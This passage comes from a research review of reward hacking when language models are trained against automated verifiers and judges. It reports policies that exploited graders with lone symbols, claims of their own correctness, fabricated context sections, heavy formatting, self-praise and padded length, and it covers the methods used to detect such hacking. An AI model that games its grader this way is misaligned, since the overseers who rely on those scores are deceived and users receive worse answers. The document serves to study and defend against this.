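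One likely reason is that the verifier was trained on genuine attempts by a strong reasoning model, so it learned to match differently written answers but probably saw few worthless ones. A rough calculation from the static results suggests that the model accepted about 5% of ordinary wrong answers both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its acceptance of lone symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, and of answers that begin with a claim that they are correct from 21.7% to 35.0%. Its acceptance of random characters fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy exploited those too.

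These differences seem too small to explain why only one version failed in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the untuned model, but the same policy found nearly the same weaknesses in the fine-tuned one. The difference in the verifiers' prompts may have mattered more. The prompt for untuned models left out the question and said to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the prompt for fine-tuned verifiers included the question and had no such instruction. Zhao and colleagues had already found that removing the question sharply reduced false acceptances in mathematics.

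Chance is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues report one run per verifier on each dataset. When Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment ten times, only half the runs collapsed.

xVerify did better. Over 550 rounds, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% with the program alone. Huang and colleagues argue that a verifier that reasons in writing can be misled by its own text, as happened with the bracket, while one that answers directly, like xVerify, can't. This explanation is plausible, but xVerify is also larger than the verifier that failed and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

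### When the answers are more than numbers

The case for model-based verifiers depends on the type of answer the policy has to write. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two datasets with three verifiers. One dataset, DeepScaleR, has mostly numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, which they created, has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The policy's average benchmark score was 13.3% before training. The table gives its average score after training, in percent.

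| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (program) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. On the Principia Collection, the program gave the policy little to learn from because it rejected correct answers, such as −4in when the reference was −4ni with a differently typeset i. The large model worked well. Training with General-Verifier made the policy worse, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

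Aggarwal and colleagues also compared verifiers on 168 answers that people had labelled, choosing only answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3. They mention 13 model-based verifiers and list results for nine, which agreed with the human labels on 82% to 95% of the answers. Math-Verify agreed on only 6%, because o3 was usually right when the two disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure Math-Verify's general accuracy.

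Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejected 70 of the 168 answers and wrongly accepted 88. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so these counts can't show how common either error is. But they do show that the near-perfect precision Huang and colleagues measured on simpler answers may not carry over to complicated ones.

General-Verifier had the lowest precision of the nine models. About 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference would matter more in training, because false positives make up a larger share of accepted answers when correct answers are rare, and the untrained policy solved only about 11% of the problems in a related benchmark. The decline would also be explained if the policy had learned to exploit the verifier, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not compare the training reward with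 an outside evaluator's scores, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage as a grader because it had also written the problems and supplied the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts. It was therefore checking the policy against its own solutions. Still, the policy it graded improved on benchmarks from other sources, including the AIME, so the gain was more than closer agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

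### A small model for rejected answers

Xu and colleagues built their verifier, TinyV, solely to recover correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half of them correct, to reply True or False without written reasoning. Because TinyV runs only on rejected answers, it added just 6% to the training time. A version that reasoned first gave similar results, but training a policy with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

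Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on questions chosen because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them. TinyV raised average benchmark accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

For the first policy, nearly all the gain came from one benchmark, a set of 250 questions compiled by Xu and colleagues whose answers are hard to verify. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points. Prime Verifier scored those three, so it may have missed some correct answers and understated the improvement.

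Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Like the design that failed for Huang and colleagues, TinyV uses a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that can overturn any rejection. The model is also prompted to look for correct answers that a checker has missed. Its direct verdicts may make it more robust, as they may for xVerify.

The absence of a collapse is weak evidence of safety because the training was short. Each run generated 480,000 answers (5,000 questions, 12 passes and eight answers per question). Huang and colleagues' policy had generated about 3.7 million answers by the time its reward diverged from GPT-4o's on DeepScaleR.

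### Combining rules and models

When a checker rejects a correct answer, the policy usually loses a chance to learn, but accepting a wrong answer that the policy can exploit trains it to produce that answer more often. This favors rule-based checkers for questions with simple answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also cite a study in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify in static tests but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

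The choice is harder when rules miss half the correct answers, as Math-Verify did on the general-science questions. Gupta and Joshi found that some researchers recommend putting precision first, while others recommend minimizing the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The sum is a reasonable guide if errors are random, but it gives no extra weight to errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

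Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone when they have high precision and high recall. Otherwise, they recommend rules backed by a model, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. In their experiments, adding the untuned model improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by about 26%.

The order of the two verifiers matters less than which one makes the final decision. A program whose rejections were final would have stopped the lone bracket, since "{" is not a complete mathematical expression, but it would not stop a well-formed wrong answer. Huang and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

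Another combination uses the model only to estimate how often the rules are wrong, not to reward individual answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a small model re-marks about 10% of the answers the rules reject, and the training algorithm adjusts its updates for the estimated error rate. With real verifiers, the method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone, but no one has tested it against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

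## Formatting, length and self-praise

Judges also reward features that good answers often have, such as headings, extra detail and a reassuring tone. A policy that overdoes these is harder to spot than one that answers with a bracket or a blank space, which anyone would notice after reading a few outputs, because its responses still look like answers.

### Wrong answers with headings and bullet points

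Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case Su found by accident while comparing reward mixtures for a project on teaching models when to decline a question. Su used GRPO to train each of four policies on each of four mixtures, for 16 runs in total. One policy was Qwen3-4B, and one mixture contained only HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The judge for these questions, GPT-4o, saw the reference answer and followed a long published prompt, with many worked examples, for grading answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Only a verdict of correct earned a reward.

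During training, Su also tested the policies on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that none of them trained on, and again used GPT-4o as the grader. For about 400 updates, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers from the Qwen3-4B run trained only on HotpotQA. Over the next few hundred updates, the acceptance rate rose to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

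Training on unrelated questions could hardly have taught a small model nearly all the answers to SimpleQA, so Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Of the accepted responses, 85% lacked it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of accepted responses, but its table shows it is a share of all responses.) Before training, 8.0% of responses had contained the reference answer, so there is no sign that the policy had learned any facts. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the responses, and 16.0% contained the reference answer.

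The post does not explain why the training curve reaches about 95% when the final sample gives 31.3%. The word-match figures cover only the final sample.

To rule out random variation in the grading, Su ran the judge five times on the same responses. The judge accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them on SimpleQA and between 48.7% and 51.3% on HotpotQA. Between 95% and 97% of the responses got the same grade all five times, so a majority vote over repeated grades would have changed very little.

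On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points. Su writes that none of this changes the factual content, but also describes the "Key context" sections as fabricated. Invented background that supports a wrong answer is more than formatting, and it could persuade a judge for different reasons than headings do.

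### The reformatting test

To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing responses without changing the answers, then had the same judge grade them again. Su repeated the test using a newer OpenAI model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", to reformat the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge accepted.

| Qwen3-4B policy | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the newer model |
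|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | not reported |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only (exploited the judge) | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only (exploited the judge) | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

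GPT-4o's reformatting raised the other policies' SimpleQA scores by 11 to 12 points, more than tripling them. On HotpotQA, it raised their scores by 7 to 13 points but lowered the exploiting policy's by 4. Su concludes that GPT-4o gives structured answers higher scores and that the exploiting policy's style already scored so well that any change lowered its score. The second conclusion fits the HotpotQA results, although a loss of 4 points is only six responses out of 150. But it doesn't fit the SimpleQA results, where reformatting raised the exploiting policy's score by 10 points.

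The test is convincing only if the reformatters did not change the substance of the answers. Both probably have far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model, and either could have corrected an answer or added a true detail while reformatting. Su does not report how many of the reformatted responses contained the reference answer, which would have shown whether this happened. The newer model's larger gains could come from better formatting or from adding more of its own knowledge. Even if formatting explains all of the untrained model's 12-point gain, the exploiting policy had gained 26 points, so something else must have helped it, perhaps the invented context.

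Su then replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line version. The judge now checks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer, and must reply either "correct" or "incorrect". Su also set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the verdicts. Su has since trained many more policies with this judge and seen no further hacking.

That is encouraging, but the old prompt had failed in only one of the 12 runs that used it. The other four of the 16 runs used only mathematics questions and never used this judge. Su changed the length of the prompt, the examples, the labels and the temperature together, so it is unclear which change mattered, if any did. Grading the exploiting policy's saved responses with the new prompt would have been a more direct test, but the post does not report one.

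All of this comes from one run, described in a blog post. The word match is crude, since it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently and can count a response that mentions the right words without giving them as the answer. It counted 8.0% of the untrained model's SimpleQA responses as correct, while GPT-4o judged 5.3% correct. But errors of that size can't account for the gap between 31.3% and 6.7%.

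### A judge with a planted bias

A real judge has many preferences at once, which is why Su could not separate the effects of headings, length and invented context. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by giving a judge a preference of their own choosing. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

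score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards that does not make an answer better. Reward hacking occurs when this term rises during training but true quality does not. With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe the two terms separately.

Their environment, called CHERRL, adds a bias that the researchers can observe:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × *b*

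One judge scores the answer against a rubric, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. Another judge looks for a single chosen feature, and *b* is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.1 if it has the feature, which is more than a perfect answer gets without it.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They used two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In each run they planted one of four biases, none of which favored length. The lexical bias favored particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and closings with "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias, the closest to flattery, favored kind or reassuring remarks. The format bias favored a rigid three-part structure, and the self-praise bias favored answers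 that commend themselves.

The clean score forms part of the reward, so it is not quite an outside evaluator. A policy could also exploit flaws in the clean judge, and the clean score would not reveal it. As a check, two of the researchers hand-scored responses from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

### How soon the policy found each bias

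Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which enough outputs earned the bonus (with the threshold set between 16% and 24%) and enough of the highest-scoring outputs showed the feature (between 15% and 30%). They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. The benchmark is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

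| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

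Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both benchmarks. All six policies did worse than those trained without a planted bias, but two of the HealthBench policies still ended slightly above their starting score. Onset is when a policy starts using the feature, and its answers don't necessarily get worse at that point.

Much of the damage did not show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the same features.

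They explain the timing with the odds ratio, which compares how often the feature appeared in good answers (clean score above 0.5) and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so the odds of it appearing in a good answer were about half the odds of it appearing in a poor one. When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them, so those features spread even before the bonus has much effect. A feature more common in poor answers doesn't spread early in this way.

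But there were only six runs, and the ratio is noisy. In the format run it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60, a shift of 0.15, while the ratios of the four earliest exploits differ by at most 0.23. Only the contrast between self-praise and the other features is clear. Frequency may matter at least as much as association, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes. Once a feature appeared, a bonus of 0.5 would outweigh most losses in quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench never took hold because those features were rare.

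The "feel free" exploit began earlier when the bonus was larger. It began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0.

Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. The "feel free" exploit went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, but the format exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues think the three-part format was hard for a small model to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced this format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. A larger policy might not have this difficulty.

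### Finding the onset without a clean score

Ordinary training provides no clean score, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to find the onset from the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards at each step, which a developer would normally have. The agent could sample outputs, count features and run code. In its successful searches, it compared early and late outputs, identified a likely change, counted how often it occurred at steps in between, and then searched more closely around the steps where the count rose.

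With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent's estimate was within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs. In the format run it was 82 steps late, but still inside the range that the thresholds gave. Its errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 269 for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on a Sonnet model and 274 on an Opus model. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points, missed the hacking in three runs, and showing it the rewards did not help. A search by the specialized agent cost about five cents.

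These results are promising for auditing a finished run. The agent could start from late outputs, where the exploit was obvious, and work backwards, which a developer watching a run in progress can't do. All six records contained hacking, so the test didn't measure the rate of false alarms. The two runs in which the planted bias never took hold would have been suitable for measuring it. The agent was also better at identifying when a change occurred than at describing it. It classified the "feel free" exploit as length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence.

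### Policies that vouch for their own answers

Self-praise also appears when nobody has planted a bias. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Their judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the policy earned a reward of 1 only if the response met them all. In early experiments, the policy began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The judge apparently accepted these claims as evidence that the response met the criteria.

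He et al. added two criteria to every list. A response must be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and complete, without a last sentence that breaks off. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward, so self-praise doesn't help the policy when the judge notices it. If the reward were the share of criteria met, failing one criterion out of ten would lose only a tenth of the full reward, and self-praise could still raise the total if it persuaded the judge to mark two other criteria as met.

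According to He and colleagues, the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and the artifacts and overlong responses returned when they removed the criteria. They give no figures for this. They also fine-tuned the judge on grading by human experts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.52 to 0.73. They report that policies exploited the fine-tuned judge less than the original.

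The trained policy met every criterion on 58.1% of the prompts in their benchmark, up from 51.4%, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the outside evaluator. This suggests a real improvement, although o3-mini agreed with the human experts no better than the fine-tuned judge did and may share some of its weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues cite reports of related behavior in other training projects, where policies opened their answers with flattery, praised themselves in tasks with images, or explained far too much in writing tasks. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring have also written text addressed to the judge.

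### Length

Researchers have known for years that judges overrate long answers. Gao and colleagues used length as their example of what a proxy reward model gets wrong. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the reward gained in training on human preferences came from longer answers rather than better ones.

Length inflation persists with newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Under ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When trained with length control instead, the same model scored 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the gain did not require the extra text.

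With the smaller policy, ordinary GRPO nearly tripled the length of answers on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9, while the length-controlled version raised it to 44.1. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so they are not fully independent of the bias that Li, Lou and colleagues were trying to remove.

A judge can cause this growth without scoring length as such. *Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer on average than the incorrect ones. The same algebra applies to verdicts that may be mistaken. If a judge accepts a share *s* of a group, then adding up each answer's advantage multiplied by its length gives a total proportional to

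√(*s*(1 − *s*)) × (average length of accepted answers − average length of rejected answers)

A positive total pushes the policy toward longer answers. *Cliff* concludes that a policy can't hack the reward through length, because longer answers gain only if they are correct more often. That holds when the reward is based on true correctness. If a judge prefers long answers for their own sake, the difference in length is positive regardless of quality, and training amplifies the preference.

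Part of the growth in length can also come from the algorithm. *λ-GRPO* points out that ordinary GRPO spreads a single reward across all the tokens of an answer. A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, even if the judge is unbiased.

### Length penalties

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward to discourage long answers can harm training under GRPO. Normally, eight wrong answers in a group all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With a penalty, their rewards differ by length alone, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny penalty produces advantages of normal size. The policy then learns to write shorter wrong answers. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths, the answers shrank quickly each time and the task reward suffered.

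Some earlier methods avoid this by penalizing length only in correct answers, which works if every reward is 0 or 1 but not if a reward model gives scores in between. Li, Lou and colleagues scale the reward instead:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + *c* × length ÷ average length in the group)

Here *c* sets how strongly length reduces the reward. At their chosen value of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. They chose the largest *c* at which an average-length answer with the top reward would almost never get a negative advantage. At *c* = 1, the policy learned mainly to be brief.

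The comparison with the group's average matters because hard questions need longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues also trained policies on mathematics with correctness as the reward. Ordinary GRPO reached 41.0% on the 2024 AIME, and a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered this to 32.5%. Their method reached 44.0% with about a third fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO. Another method that compares lengths within a group kept its AIME score, but its score on the easier problems of MATH fell from 87% to 61% at its stronger setting.

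Scaling the reward by length works only if the judge grades short answers correctly. If a judge accepts a blank space, the formula gives it the highest reward in the group because it incurs almost no length penalty. Length control would also have strengthened the exploit in the run where "Thought Process:" earned the reward. With rubric judges, a longer answer that makes more claims can meet more criteria, so a length penalty may remove useful content along with the padding.

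Developers can also correct the judge by training reward models that ignore length or by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, as DeepSeek-AI did. This leaves the reward itself unchanged, but it helps only if answers are growing because the judge prefers longer ones.

### Confident wording and plausible errors

No one appears to have published a training run that isolates the effect of confident wording on a judge. The nearest evidence concerns wrong answers that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K, using their own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy, measured with an answer key the judge never saw, stayed at 20%. Zhou found the same pattern with three random seeds.

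These figures imply that the judge accepted at least 65% of wrong answers before training, and that training raised this to at least 92%. Zhou argues that a judge shown a candidate answer scores how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. A confident tone could help make an answer plausible, but so could tidy working or a number of about the right size, and the acceptance rates don't distinguish between them. CHERRL's method could isolate the effect of tone if the planted bonus went to answers that express certainty.

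## Rubric-scored answers in medicine and science

A rubric should make it harder for an answer to succeed on appearance alone, because the judge has to check specific points instead of forming an overall impression. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how well this works for medical and scientific questions. They found that judges credited criteria that the answers did not meet. Separately, even with a judge that applied the rubric well, the policy raised its score while other judges rated its answers as getting worse.

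The judge's marks combine into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

All the criteria in these experiments have positive weights, so the reward is simply the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a severe allergic reaction has three criteria. Naming the right drug and its dose is worth 5 points, advising the reader to call an ambulance is worth 3, and using plain language is worth 2. An answer meets the last two criteria and names the drug but gives no dose. A strict judge awards 5 points out of 10, a reward of 0.5. A lenient judge accepts the drug name without the dose and gives the full reward of 1. The same answer with the dose added would also get 1 from the lenient judge, so training on that reward doesn't teach the policy to include the dose.

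The judges' instructions were to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, except where the criterion merely listed examples. The errors described below happened despite that instruction.

### Two judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, and had about 26 criteria per medical question. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B. They did only one run for each combination of subject and judge, all with the same training settings.

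The outside evaluator was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judges.

In a static test on the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use judges of its quality.

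### Credits that the whole panel rejects

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues had each policy answer the same 300 test questions. They then picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

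If a judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and the panel accepts five, splits on one and unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The measure counts only criteria the judge newly credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the policy's total reward was unearned. The rate can rise because the policy fools the judge more often, or because it makes fewer real gains, which makes the judge's mistakes a larger share of the newly credited criteria.

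Judging by the panel's scores, the policies trained with the weak judge stopped making real gains before training ended. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. In science, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The claim in the paper's abstract that the weak judge's gains "do not transfer" to the panel is too strong, because the medical policy still finished well above its starting point, although the panel detected no further improvement in the second half of training.

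HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, gave a similar picture. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its questions.

| Update | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at update 200, and the policy then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its listed scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score rose until update 350 and then stayed roughly level.

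Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger policies therefore gave better medical answers without exploiting the judge noticeably more or less, which fits Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes.

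All this assumes that the panel is right when it disagrees with the judge. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", on a scale from 0 to 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is close to the agreement between human graders on similar tasks. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

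GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of its credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a credit counts as exploited only if all three panel members reject it, but this rule doesn't protect against a mistake that all three make. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it scored only 76.3 and 74.5. However, the experts graded only a fixed set of answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not answers from a policy trained against either judge.

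### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from both sides, then wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the answer gives only the drug |
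| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why a test is necessary, and the answer only recommends the test |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the answer says that blood volume changes |

In nearly all the first-row errors, as with the missing dose, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. About 3% of all errors involved a list that was too short. In the last row, the judge usually checked little more than whether the answer was on the right topic.

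GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly identical for the two judges and barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. A simpler possible explanation is that both judges worked from the same rubrics. If many criteria combine several requirements, any judge will make many of its mistakes on those criteria. In that case, splitting criteria such as "names the drug and its dose" in two would remove some of the errors without a better judge, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not try this.

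The stable proportions also suggest that the policy did not converge on a single exploit. An answer that touches on a required point without fully making it looks normal, so a reader would have to check it against the rubric to notice the problem.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

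gap = average over answers of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more likely when the policy is given the rubric that shaped them. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

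This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the 0.38 it reached without the rubric after training under the weak judge. This gap is not very surprising, since many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so the target did not get worse.

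In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate well, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked around the middle of training, within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's reward. In the medical runs, the two peaks coincided for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and the gap peaked 75 updates before the panel's reward for the largest policy. The training reward gave no sign of the peak in the panel's reward, because it was still at or near its highest value when training ended.

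Longer answers do not explain the pattern. Answers grew more under the weak judge (to about four times their original length in medicine) than under the strong one, yet the gap stalled under the weak judge.

### When the rubric leaves things out

An answer can meet a rubric's criteria and still be poor. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

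When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

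A stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science when the policy trained with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer could mislead.

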